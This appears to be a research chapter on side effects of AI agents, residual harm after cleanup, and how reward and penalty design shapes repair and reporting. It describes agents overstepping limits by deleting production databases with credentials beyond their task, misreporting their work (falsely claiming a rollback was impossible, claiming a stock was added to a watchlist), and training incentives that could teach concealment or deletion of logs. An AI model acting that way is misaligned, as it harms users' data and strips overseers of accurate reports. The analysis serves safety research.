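Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, tested a penalty with an explicit refund in a more complicated world. SafeLife is a grid of cells that follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell lives or dies depending on how many living neighbours it has. The agent can add or remove cells. In one task, it earns points for removing red patterns and should leave fragile green patterns alone. Some levels also contain *spawners*, which keep producing random yellow patterns.

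During training, the agent lost λ points whenever a cell changed from its starting value and regained them if it reset the cell. The penalty ignored the agent's own cell and its goals. When the agent itself had disturbed the cell, the regained points were recovery credit. Apart from discounting, changing a cell and changing it back added nothing to the total, as with the potential-based rewards described earlier. But the penalty applied regardless of who had changed the cell, so the agent also lost points for each new yellow cell and regained them by removing it.

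The table shows the average results for removing patterns in levels with spawners. Wainwright and Eckersley measured disruption by comparing the board with how it would have developed without the agent, and expressed it as a share of the maximum possible disruption. Because the yellow patterns are random, they score about 0.1 even if the agent never touches them.

| Penalty per cell (λ) | Task performance | Steps taken | Disruption of green patterns | Disruption of yellow patterns |
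| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.76 | 131 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 988 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 998 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

With a penalty of 0.5, the agent did almost as much of its task as before, but it stayed in the level more than seven times as long and disrupted nearly all the yellow patterns. Wainwright and Eckersley explain that destroying the newly formed patterns brought the board closer to its starting state. With the largest penalty, the yellow patterns survived only because the agent did almost nothing.

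The same kind of penalty worked better when the agent was the main source of change. In levels without spawners, a penalty of 1 per cell reduced disruption of green patterns from 0.27 to 0.19, while task performance fell from 0.76 to 0.70. In levels with spawners, agents that had learned to build patterns rather than remove them barely disturbed the yellow patterns at penalties up to 1, so skill at removal was probably part of the reason other agents attacked those patterns.

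This behaviour is interference, because the agent destroyed patterns it hadn't made. It isn't reward farming, since the agent only got back what it had already lost for each new cell. But it suggests that reinforcement learning can teach an agent to recover lost reward, even when doing so takes hundreds of extra steps and destroys things nobody asked it to remove.

### Side effects in language-model agents

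Coding agents have behaved similarly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), its coding models were more likely to attempt data-destroying actions when they encountered edits the user had made during the task. OpenAI doesn't attribute this to an impact penalty, so only the behaviour resembles what happened in SafeLife. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. It later tested GPT-5.5 on preserving users' changes too.

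That reward depends on who made a change. A comparable rule in SafeLife would have protected the yellow patterns, which the starting-state baseline did not. But the reward doesn't apply to changes the agent made itself, so it gives the database agent no reason to avoid deleting the customer table or to restore it afterwards.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) points out that most research on unrequested changes by language-model agents tests finished agents instead of changing how they learn. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility to language models without training the models on it. Before each action, a set of overseers, which can be smaller models, scores the agent's options and a cautious default such as doing nothing. The penalty on an option is the total difference between its scores and those of the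 default. The system picks the option with the best balance of usefulness and penalty, and it strengthens the penalty after bad outcomes and weakens it after good ones.

Each comparison starts from the present state, so a repair doesn't cancel any earlier penalty. The method also penalizes large differences in either direction. If the overseers thought that restoring the customer table was much better than doing nothing, the restore would get a large penalty, just like an action they thought was much worse. The agent would still restore the table if it estimated a large enough benefit. Penalizing only options that score below the default would remove this obstacle.

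The authorization lists in *Task Success Is Not Enough* need no baseline. Such a list could handle both earlier cases by allowing an agent to take the vase off the belt but not put it back, and to open the door and close it again. However, someone has to write a list for every task, and impact penalties were meant to avoid that work.

In the benchmark's tests, when the researchers told three models to follow a confirmation policy, runs with unauthorized changes fell by 52–71%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, by 13–17 percentage points. If a developer trained on task completion alone, that loss would be part of the cost of care, k in the earlier formula. Some of the loss may come from the benchmark's design, which doesn't simulate a full conversation after the agent asks a question.

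An authorization list can also discourage repairs. If the list for the database task allows only the deletion of the test table, restoring the customer table is a second unauthorized change. The benchmark's main figure counts runs rather than individual changes, so the restore wouldn't make the result worse. But an agent that lost a point for every unauthorized change would lose 1 point for deleting the customer table and 2 for deleting and restoring it.

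## Harm that remains after cleanup

In a shop that is open for business, restoring the customer table would rarely undo the wrong deletion completely, though most of the examples so far have assumed that it does. Customers try to buy things while the table is missing, and other software reacts to its absence.

Residual harm is measured against a world without the unsafe step, and comparing with the state just before that step can give a different answer. Suppose the shop takes 20 orders an hour. At 3 pm the agent deletes the customer table, which stops the checkout from working. At 5 pm it restores an exact copy from just before the deletion. The database now has everything it had at 3 pm, but it lacks the 40 orders the shop would have taken if the agent had deleted the right table.

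As a formula:

residual harm = total loss with the unsafe step and the cleanup − total loss without the unsafe step

Both totals cover everyone affected and include what happens after the repair. If 15 of the 40 customers come back the next day, the shop has lost 25 orders. Losses that would have happened anyway cancel out. If the shop's payment provider was down from 4 pm to 5 pm, the agent isn't responsible for the 20 orders that failed in that hour.

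This reference world leaves out only the unsafe step and keeps the rest of the task. The inaction baseline leaves out everything the agent did, so it would also count the deletion of the test accounts as a change. Nobody can observe the reference world on a live system, so the shop would have to estimate it, perhaps from sales at the same time last week. In a simulator, researchers can run the task with and without the unsafe step. *UndoBench* (2026) already pairs runs with and without a fault, though it does so to separate skill at recovery from skill at the task.

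### Five kinds of residual harm

Now suppose the agent made no copy and rolls the whole database back to its 2 am backup. The shop has taken 120 orders since then. The table shows five kinds of harm that could remain.

| Kind of harm | What happens in the shop |
| --- | --- |
| Damage while the fault stood | 40 checkouts fail between 3 pm and 5 pm |
| Lasting losses | The day's 120 orders disappear from the database |
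| Disclosed information | The agent posts some customer records on a public forum while looking for help |
| Reactions by people and systems | The shop's software tells customers that their orders no longer exist, and some of them buy elsewhere |
| Lost records of what happened | The rollback erases the log of the day's changes, so staff can't tell whose orders are missing |

At 5 pm, a grader confirms that the test table is gone and that the customer table contains the right customers. The grader doesn't check the orders, because the task wasn't about them, and the agent passes.

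Repairing a fault faster reduces the harm it does, but no repair can undo harm that people have already suffered. Alexey Grigorev, the engineer directing the agent in the DataTalks.Club accident mentioned earlier, writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026) that Amazon restored everything, including 1,943,200 rows in one table of course answers. But the platform had been offline for about a day, and the support plan he bought to get faster help added about 10% to his cloud costs.

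Staff can sometimes reconstruct lost data from other sources, but the work this takes is part of the harm. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes a developer whose agent reset all 22 tables of a personal website's live database. Backups saved only some of the data, and the developer had to rebuild the site and fill it again.

Disclosure is harder to reverse, because deleting a message doesn't remove what its reader has learned. In one test in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the user asks the agent to forward a colleague's email, but two emails match the description. An agent that guesses may send the wrong one. Of the benchmark's 2,211 runs, 7.6% included an unauthorized change that people outside the workspace could see. The rate ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 14.4% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The benchmark measures permission rather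 than consequences, so some of these changes would have done no harm.

Other people and systems also act on what they see before the repair. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that creates an invoice, updates a business record and notifies a customer. The agent can delete the invoice, but it can't retract a notification that has already arrived. It can send a correction, but then the customer has received two messages instead of none.

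Lost records make the other kinds of harm harder to measure and repair. 24tv.ua's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия* describes a coding agent that was clearing out a test folder. The folder contained links to the developer's real working files, and the agent followed them. In under two minutes, it deleted 48,218 files it should have kept. The version-control system still listed thousands of file names, but the files' contents and the entire change history were gone.

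### When the cleanup does the damage

Cleanup can also cause new harm. Grigorev's account begins with a fairly minor accident. He had moved to a new computer without the file that records which cloud resources already exist, so his agent, Claude Code, started creating everything a second time. He stopped it and asked it to delete only the duplicates.

The agent began by deleting the few surplus resources one at a time. Then it decided that a single command to destroy everything listed in the record file would be cleaner. But it had already replaced that file with an older copy that listed the real course platform, so the command destroyed the platform and its database, causing a day's outage. Grigorev blames himself for letting the agent run such commands, and Fortune (2026) also traces the accident to the setup of the new laptop.

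A developer who gives credit for cleanup should therefore treat each cleanup action as potentially unsafe. In Grigorev's case, an agent that left the duplicates alone would have done far less harm but received no credit for cleanup.

### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database. The founder, Crane, describes the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026).

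The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found that some credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletion of production data. In nine seconds, a single request removed the database and the backups that PocketOS could see.

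The most recent backup Crane could use was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars from companies that no longer had records of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system was still charging some newer clients that had no account in the restored database.

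Railway later recovered the missing data from its own systems. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane's announcement of the recovery on April 27. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer was "back up with all their data". Three months of reservations were gone on Saturday, as Crane had said, but the loss wasn't permanent.

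A grader that inspected the database after the recovery would probably have found nothing wrong. But Crane had already lost his Saturday, the rental companies had done a day of emergency work, and the people at their counters had faced confusion. PocketOS had also been running on the old backup until then, so someone would have had to combine any new bookings with the recovered ones.

Railway and Crane repaired the damage, so it wasn't cleanup in the sense used here, and nobody had offered the agent credit for it. The case shows only that harm can remain after all the data is recovered, and that the speed of recovery matters. Railway has since given customers 48 hours to undo such a deletion. If Crane had been able to do that within minutes, the rental companies might not have noticed anything.

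### Why final-state checks miss this harm

A final-state check can detect only what its designer chose to compare, and only if it is still there at the end. *One Success Isn't Reliability* compares final records, which has the advantage of letting agents solve a task in different ways and recover from failed calls. For 30 of its 507 tasks, the evaluator also checks the agent's final response for something the database can't show. Neither check would detect a customer's two-hour wait.

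Leading benchmarks treat an irreversible payment, deletion or message as correct if it satisfies the task, according to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory. They don't score whether the agent kept the information needed to trace the action and undo it.

Estimates of how much these checks overlook depend heavily on what researchers count. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found violations in 27–78% of runs that τ-bench had marked as successful, counting breaches of policy and misleading communication as well as wrong actions. The much lower figure of 12.8% from *Task Success Is Not Enough* covers only unauthorized changes. Many of the violations in both studies may have harmed nobody, so neither figure is an estimate of residual harm.

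The checks themselves can also be faulty. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark that resets its database and replays the correct solution to compare the two results, but never restores the agent's version. The researchers' own program scored each run after the session had ended, so it read the correct solution instead of the agent's work. Until the researchers fixed this, an agent that changed nothing and said goodbye passed the database check.

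Keeping a history of effects solves part of the problem. *UndoBench* checks both the final state and the agent's effects along the way. Suppose an agent charges a customer, receives no confirmation, charges the customer again and then refunds the second payment. The final balance is right, but the history shows two charges. In a similar check by Zhu and colleagues, an extra effect can count as a violation even if a later repair makes the current state acceptable.

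A history of the agent's own actions still omits what other people did in response. Many training environments have no such response to record because they simulate no other customers. Nobody tries to check out while the database table is missing, and no orders arrive between the backup and the restore. τ-bench, for example, simulates one customer talking to the agent.

In a simulated shop where no orders or customers arrive while the agent works, quickly restoring deleted data may leave no harm behind. An agent could learn there that deletions are harmless as long as it can reverse them, and then delete data in a real shop, where even reversible deletions can do harm. This is a prediction from theory. It suggests that adding more fields to the final check wouldn't be enough, and that the simulation itself would need orders and customers that keep arriving during the agent's work.

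### What uncharged harm does to the incentive

In the earlier example, taking care lowers the agent's score by 2 points per task, and carelessness raises the chance of an accident by 0.1. If every repair passes the check, the agent scores an average of 1.9 points more per task by being careless.

Now suppose each repair looks complete but leaves harm of 30, measured in the same units. Carelessness then causes an average of

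0.1 × 30 = 3

units of harm per task that no penalty charges. If the 2 points reflect what care really costs the company, the agent's score rises by 1.9 per task while the overall result gets worse by 1.1.

In this example, the agent gains 1.9 points from carelessness whether a repaired accident leaves residual harm of 3, 30 or 300, so the size of that harm doesn't affect its choice. Yet carelessness makes the overall result worse only if the residual harm is above 19. Raising the standing-damage penalty still doesn't help. Penalizing the agent for the residual harm would correct the incentive, provided that somebody could measure it.

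A score that ignores remaining harm also discourages thorough repair. Suppose the agent can roll the database back, which lowers its score by 1 point and leaves 30 units of harm. It can also recover the missing orders from payment records after the rollback, which lowers its score by 4 points in total and leaves 5 units of harm. If both repairs pass the check, the agent scores 3 points higher for the first, but the shop and its customers bear 25 more units of harm. Training on this score would make cleanup quicker and less thorough.

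Some haste is useful because every minute of downtime adds to the harm. It is often best to get the shop working first and recover the missing orders afterwards, much as Crane restored an old backup before reconstructing the bookings. But if the agent is scored only on the outcome and passes once the shop is working, it has no reason to recover the orders.

### How well agents repair real errors

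*SecondChance*, from November 2026, is the most detailed test of what agents leave behind after an error. Dokme and colleagues wanted errors that agents had made naturally, because an agent's own mistake often produces a success message, while an injected fault usually produces an error message.

They first had ten open-weight models attempt 487 tasks, which produced 4,568 usable attempts. The tasks came from three benchmarks:

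- τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, from which they used telecom and banking tasks with a simulated customer.
- The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), where a script makes a series of requests.
- AppWorld, where agents work with personal apps such as those for payments.

A program flagged suspicious changes, and the researchers selected 129 errors with a fixed procedure that ignored how any model later handled them. They saved the environment and the conversation just after each error. Twelve models then continued from these points, each with four levels of help. Ten models faced all 129 errors, while GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-6.1-sol faced only the 75 from the first two benchmarks, for a total of 5,760 continuations.

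To recover completely, the agent had to correct the error, leave other protected data intact and finish the original task. If a customer was involved, the agent also had to achieve what the customer wanted, follow company policy, make no false claims and tell the customer about the error.

| Help given | GPT-6.1-sol: corrected the error | GPT-6.1-sol: complete recovery | All models: corrected the error | All models: complete recovery |
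| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Notice that an earlier action was a mistake | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Location of the mistake | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Repair guidance | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

GPT-6.1-sol performed best both without help and with guidance. For most other models, learning that something was wrong, or even where it was wrong, made almost no difference. Guidance helped more because it included an explanation of what the error had changed and, if the researchers had found one, a tested way to undo it.

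Agents often left damage in place even when a fix existed. Dokme and colleagues had demonstrated a fix for 57 of the errors before testing any model, but no model corrected 12 of those 57. Deleted records were especially difficult to restore. With guidance, agents restored a deleted AppWorld record in only 2 of 60 runs, although a fix existed each time.

Corrections didn't always last either. Open-weight models corrected an error in 57 of the guided BFCL runs, but later undid the correction in 10 of them. All 10 reversals followed actions the user hadn't requested, and 9 of those runs ended with the error in place. In a separate test, the researchers' software corrected the error before the agent resumed, and agents still undid the correction in 20 of 180 runs.

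Some agents made further changes to whatever the error had affected. On telecom errors with a known fix, gpt-oss-20b did this in 26% of its guided runs without correcting the original mistake, for instance by enabling roaming again on the wrong phone line, while GPT-6.1-sol never did. Dokme and colleagues didn't judge whether each change was an error, but some fit Abdelwahab's observation that agents can make things worse while trying to fix a mistake.

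For 15 of the 129 errors, the researchers proved from the environment's code that no available action could produce the correct state. In one case, a user asked an agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist. No watchlist function was available at that point, so the agent placed an order to buy a share and then told the user that it had added the stock to the list. An agent can cancel the order, but the trading system has no way to remove it from the record.

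An unfixable state is not necessarily a serious harm. The record of a cancelled order for one share might harm nobody, depending on who uses it. The point at which correction becomes impossible is more informative. Dokme and colleagues examined 30 BFCL attempts state by state. In 9 of them, the mistaken action itself made a full correction impossible, so only prevention could have produced the correct final state. In 14, a full correction was still possible at the end, and the other 7 were unclear.

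In 40 of the 84 successful AppWorld runs, the original error remained in place. Duplicate payments among these errors are visible in the final data, so a better check could detect them. Detecting other harm would require different evidence. In an additional set of retail and airline tasks, some errors caused price differences that the agent could not reverse. Dokme and colleagues recorded these as residuals.

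These results measure repair and are only weak evidence about recklessness. Most runs began with an error inherited from another model, and the experiment involved no training. The 129 errors are also a selected sample, so they don't show how often agents make mistakes. An agent could do very well on *SecondChance* and still be careless whenever it starts with an intact database.

### Repair and concealment

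An agent that restores a damaged customer table before anyone notices may be repairing the damage, hiding it, or both. The commands can be the same in each case. The difference is whether the agent preserves the records of what happened and tells the people who need to know.

*SecondChance* requires the agent to report its error wherever there is a user. The agent may correct the error before reporting it, and may do so without asking unless the company's policy requires consent. Dokme and colleagues reason that the correction restores the user's own state and that asking takes an extra turn. In BFCL and AppWorld, there is no user to tell, so a silent repair can count as complete.

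An outcome-only score gives an agent no reason to report a repair. Telling the shop's owner about the deletion takes an extra step and doesn't change the database, so if steps carry a penalty, an agent that says nothing scores slightly higher. The difference could be much larger if the grader also reads the conversation and marks the agent down for admitting a mistake the grader would otherwise have missed. An agent trained on such a score might learn to leave the mistake out of its report, or even to delete the logs, which would be another unsafe step.

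The owner needs the report because restoring the table solves only part of the problem. Someone has to contact the customers whose orders disappeared, look for damage the agent overlooked and decide whether the agent should still have permission to delete tables. Railway made its deletions reversible because it knew about the PocketOS accident. Grigorev added independent backups and stopped letting agents run infrastructure commands. If the agent in either case had quickly repaired the damage without reporting it, the same weakness would have remained.

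Models in *SecondChance* often didn't tell the customer about an error, but mostly when the error was still in place. On telecom errors with a known fix, GPT-6.1-sol told the customer about the error in 74% of its runs without repair guidance. No other model did so in more than 6%, even though two-thirds of those runs included either a notice that something was wrong or the location of the mistake. Most of these models corrected nothing without guidance, so they can't have stayed silent to hide a repair. They may have failed to connect the notice with what they had to do next.

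When agents corrected an error, they usually reported it. Dokme and colleagues reviewed 279 corrected runs, most of them from repeated tests on the same telecom errors. They counted 157 as complete recoveries and 99 as corrections that left the rest of the task unfinished. They rejected only 6 for any reason, and set aside 17 because the record didn't show whether the agent had told the customer. Many of these agents had guidance reminding them to explain the error, so the result may not hold without it.

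Under a stricter rule that required the agent to explain the error and get the customer's agreement before correcting it, complete recoveries would fall from 157 to 93. GPT-6.1-sol often failed this rule because it fixed the problem before explaining it. For the shop, fixing first would usually be better, since waiting for permission to restore the table would prolong the outage. Asking first makes more sense when the repair could destroy something else, such as the day's orders.

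Admitting a mistake doesn't repair it. In telecom runs where the error had a known fix, gpt-oss-20b with guidance told the customer about the error 61% of the time but never corrected it. The agent in Antipov's account told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was to blame, which at least let the developer start recovering the data. The Replit agent, however, falsely claimed that a rollback was impossible, and a user who believed it might have given up on data he could still recover.

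## What economics says about cheap repair and unrewarded repair

Economists have studied how people and firms behave when the cost of their mistakes changes. Their work suggests that those who cause damage may take less care if repairing it is very cheap for them, but may neither repair nor admit it if doing so brings them nothing. A developer who removes recovery credit to keep an AI agent careful can easily end up with one that doesn't repair or admit damage.

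### Cheap rollback and the lost deposit

The first danger is moral hazard. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, by Gurpriya Bhatia and Clifford Neuman of the University of Southern California, starts from an agent that makes no mistake. A user asks it to secure a rental apartment and allows it to send the required documents and pay a holding deposit, which the user loses if the application fails. The agent pays the deposit and hands the task over to the letting agency's agent, which demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor detects that this goes beyond what the user allowed and stops the whole process. The monitor has worked correctly, but the user has lost the deposit and has no apartment. A person could have negotiated, or decided that the apartment was worth the loss of privacy.

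Bhatia and Neuman therefore want every permission with real-world effects to come with its own remedy, such as releasing money held for a payment. No remedy can recover the deposit, so they want the system to ask the user before it stops the process. But where automatic reversal works, it creates a temptation to let agents act on less certain guesses. The developer gets a smoother product, while someone else pays for the rollbacks and for any mistakes that rollbacks can't reverse.

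One proposal is to leave a lasting mark on the agent's record for every rollback, even one that restores everything. Aviation safety programmes record near misses for the same reason. The technology for such a record already exists. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a file system that lets an agent return to an earlier snapshot but keeps the abandoned changes. Rollback in some older file systems discards this evidence of what went wrong.

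The mark could discourage repair because the rollback, not the mistake, triggers it. An agent that notices its own error and leaves the damage alone would avoid the mark.

### Careless developers, users and models

Bhatia and Neuman haven't measured this moral hazard in working systems, and their hypothesis is only about developers. Users could also become careless, approving requests without reading them or no longer keeping their own backups. Grigorev tightened his safeguards after the day-long outage, but he might not have if he could have reversed the deletion in a minute.

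Training makes a model careless only if careless attempts score higher. Unlike people, the model doesn't tire of confirmation messages or want a smoother product. A mark on the model's record can lose the developer customers, but like a safety verdict, it doesn't change the model unless it is used in training. Evidence that drivers or developers take more risks is therefore of little use in predicting what training on recovery credit would do.

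Mentioning an undo command in a model's instructions can also change its behaviour within a single run, even if the model was never trained on recovery credit. Researchers can test this directly.

### Risk compensation in people

Safety engineers call the human version of this effect *risk compensation*. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, and that the resulting deaths offset the lives the equipment saved. In 1982 Gerald Wilde proposed a stronger theory, that people adjust their behaviour until their risk returns to a level they accept. If that theory were right, a backup would reduce people's risk only until they adjusted to having it.

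The evidence for the strong version is poor. Drivers with anti-lock brakes follow the car in front more closely, but riskier behavior usually offsets only a small part of a safety gain. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), people who buy more insurance against natural disasters even tend to take more precautions, apparently because worried people do both. Comparing developers with and without good backups would run into the same problem, since careful developers probably have both backups and strict checks. A fair test would assign the backups at random.

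A backup can reduce harm overall even if it makes developers less careful, an effect called risk compensation. Suppose a reliable backup makes a developer so much less careful that wrong deletions double, from 1 to 2 in every 100 tasks, but the backup reverses nine in ten of them. Permanent losses still fall from 1 to 0.2 per 100 tasks. The backup does harm overall only if the extra deletions leave enough harm after recovery to outweigh that reduction.

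### Agents trained behind a shield

The closest result for learning agents is about preventing damage rather than repairing it. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A *shield* calculated the risk of a collision several steps ahead and blocked moves that were too dangerous. With some shields, the agent also lost 100 points for each blocked move. After training, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one. The table shows results for agents whose reward encouraged them to risk cutting off the other snake.

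| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield, no penalty for blocked moves | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, penalty for blocked moves | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, penalty for blocked moves | 741 | 925 |

All the agents did about equally well behind a shield. Without one, those that had trained behind a shield won fewer games and, in tests during training, collided more often.

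Könighofer and colleagues explain that an agent behind a plain shield never loses points for a collision, so a dangerous move can look as good as a safe one. Penalizing blocked moves only partly solved the problem. They suggest that the agent may learn less from a penalty for a move that could later lead to a collision than from the collision itself.

These agents had too little experience of what happens when care fails. They didn't weigh care against convenience, so this isn't quite moral hazard. A rollback that erased both the accident and its penalty could deprive an agent of the same experience during training. If the trainer restored the database but kept the penalty, the agent could still learn from the mistake.

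*Learning to Undo* (2025) reports an apparently opposite result. Agents walking beside a cliff in a small simulated world had at least 99.8% fewer catastrophic failures when they could roll back to their previous position. Rollback alone produced nearly all of the benefit. But the method assumes the agent can always go back, so this result is closer to the Snake agents' games with a shield than to those without one.

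External guardrails can also make language models look safer than they are. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) studied models that could carry out simulated financial transactions, and concluded that guardrails may prevent visible harm while the model keeps attempting violations. A developer testing whether an undo command makes an agent careless therefore has to count attempted violations as well as damage.

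### Telling a model that it can undo an action

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly testing whether language models take more risk when they know about an undo command. In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, but two reservations have that name. The agent should ask which one the user means. In the main experiments, the researchers told the agent in the cancellation tool's description that the action is permanent. For 13 models, they also ran a version in which they told the agent it could undo the action at any time and gave it a tool for doing so.

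Models that had held back from the permanent action often went ahead with the reversible one. When the request named one clear reservation first and the ambiguous one second, four of the 13 models acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often. When the search tool returned only the first match and its description said so, three acted 29 to 38 points more often.

Some of this is sensible, because a wrong cancellation does less harm if the agent can reverse it, so an agent that always asked first would waste the user's time. Zhao and colleagues accept acting under doubt as long as the agent tells the user while there is still time to undo the action. The models mostly didn't tell the user, and an undo command is of little use to someone who doesn't know that anything needs undoing. When the search result showed one reservation and said that there were two, 12 of the 13 models cancelled a reservation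 in at least some runs, and 11 of those 12 mentioned the other match in at most half of those runs.

The experiment measured whether agents acted on an ambiguous request, not whether they made fewer checks or skipped backups. No comparable test seems to have told agents about a backup. The experiment also left out the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra. These models always looked up the second reservation when the search result included it in its count, and then never took the permanent action. They may or may not be as careful when the action is reversible.

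Some developers already tell agents that going back is easy. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) instructs agents that using a rollback tool is "usually cheaper than patching a bad trajectory". This is reasonable advice for an agent stuck on a failing plan, but it could also make a risky first attempt look easy to undo.

An agent can be wrong about what an undo command does. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three conditions for exact restoration: someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to write it back without help, and no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it. In the paper's file tests, restoring a saved copy erased edits that someone else had made in the meantime. Its draft catalogue of 536 agent tools rates only 31 as allowing exact restoration. When one author reviewed 148 of the ratings with help from an AI,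 he judged 67 tools harder to reverse than the catalogue said and only six easier. If developers also overestimate how reversible their tools are, agents will take risks with actions that they can't fully undo.

### Why repair needs its own reward

Suppose a developer worries so much about carelessness that they remove the final state from the agent's score and keep only a step penalty of 18, just above the 17 that made care worthwhile in the earlier example. Once the agent has deleted the customer table, it has lost those 18 points whatever it does next. Trying to restore the table would lose it another point and earn nothing, so it scores higher if it stops. If the developer also includes a standing-damage penalty of 20, attempting a restore that works nine times in ten still loses the agent 1 point but saves it 18 on average.

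The agent's next action depends on the difference between the penalties for its options, not their size. Economists call this *marginal deterrence*. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) traces the term to George Stigler's 1970 work. If the law punished robbery as severely as murder, a robber would face no extra punishment for killing a witness. A judge that marks a whole attempt unsafe after one unsafe action, as in AgentDoG, creates the same problem, because after the first wrong deletion, a second can't make the verdict any worse.

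Firms that pollute face a similar choice. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, points out that a firm that hides a violation pays for cleanup only if the authorities catch it, so undetected spills stay where they are. A firm that reports its violation has no reason to wait, so it cleans up sooner.

An agent can also repair the damage silently. But it often can't complete the repair alone. In the two accidents described earlier, Amazon and Railway had to recover the data. In such cases the agent's report may be the most useful part of its cleanup, because it alerts people who can do more.

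### When reporting beats hiding

Kaplow and Shavell worked out when a rational offender will report. Let r be the penalty for someone who reports, s the penalty for someone who hides the act and is caught, and p the chance of being caught. Hiding costs ps on average, so the offender reports if

r ≤ ps

Suppose the database agent loses 18 points if it reports the wrong deletion. If it hides the deletion, a reviewer has a 30% chance of discovering it. For reporting to score higher, the penalty for hiding must satisfy

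0.3 × s > 18, so s > 18 / 0.3 = 60

This is the total penalty on discovery, so the penalty for concealment must add more than 42 points to the original 18. If writing the report also takes 1 point, s must exceed 63.3.

| Chance of discovery | Average loss from hiding if the penalty stays at 18 | Penalty for hiding above which reporting scores higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.8 | 180 |
| 30% | 5.4 | 60 |
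| 50% | 9 | 36 |
| 90% | 16.2 | 20 |
| 100% | 18 | 18 |

Without an extra penalty for hiding, the step penalty also stops preventing carelessness. At a 30% chance of discovery, an agent that hides its accidents loses an average of 5.4 points for each one instead of 18. In the earlier example, being careful raised the agent's score only if each accident lost it more than 17 points, so the agent would again score higher by guessing which table to delete.

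An amnesty would have the same effect. If the agent lost nothing for accidents it reported, it would have good reason to report them but little reason to avoid them. Kaplow and Shavell avoid this by setting the penalty for reporting, r, equal to the expected penalty for hiding, ps, so the law deters as well as before. The authority saves money because it no longer has to investigate people who report. It must still check those who report nothing, or the chance of detection, p, falls and offenders do better by hiding.

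Reviewer mistakes make this harder. Suppose the reviewer checks 30% of runs but misses one hidden deletion in five. The chance of discovery is then 24%, and the penalty for hiding has to rise to 75 points. If the reviewer also wrongly accuses 5% of the innocent runs it checks, an innocent agent loses 0.3 × 0.05 × 75, or about 1.1 points per run. The difference between an accident and a clean run then falls from 18 to about 16.9 points, and the agent again scores higher on average by being careless.

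### Where trained agents differ from people and firms

This arithmetic applies to a trained agent only to the extent that training reproduces the comparison of average penalties. A firm can read the law and work out what hiding would cost, but an agent learns from its own attempts. Training can therefore reinforce reporting only if the agent sometimes reports, and discourage hiding only if a reviewer sometimes catches it.

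Economists also treat a rare, large penalty as a good substitute for a frequent, small one. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) sets the right fine at the harm divided by the chance of detection. A harm of $1,000 with a 25% chance of detection therefore calls for a fine of $4,000. A fine of $10,000 with a 10% chance of detection deters just as well and lets the authorities spend less on detection.

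This substitution works badly with GRPO, which can respond too weakly to rare penalties. For example, eight attempts all end in the same accident. Four agents report it and lose 18 points, and four hide it, each with a 30% chance of discovery. If the penalty for being caught is 60, reporting and hiding earn the same on average, but GRPO favours hiding. In about a quarter of such groups the reviewer catches nobody, and every agent that hid the accident gets an advantage of +1. When the reviewer catches someone, the large penalty also raises the standard deviation, which reduces the penalty's effect. The average update favours reporting only when the penalty for hiding is above about 120, twice what the economic formula requires. Kaplow and Shavell note that people who dislike risk prefer the certain penalty for reporting, whereas GRPO favours the uncertain penalty for hiding in this example.

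Unlike governments, developers can make discovery certain during training, because a simulator can record every action. The step penalty then applies whether or not the agent reports. But an agent that could never hide anything in training has not practiced being honest when hiding might work. To teach this, a developer would have to include attempts in which the agent's report affects the information the scorer receives.

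The simulator also makes it easier to penalize missing precautions. Polinsky and Shavell compare fines for causing harm with fines for failing to take a reasonable precaution. If the precaution costs $700 and the chance of detection is 25%, a fine above $2,800 is enough to deter omitting it. The authority has to know which precautions were reasonable, which is often difficult in court but may be easier in a training task the developer designed.

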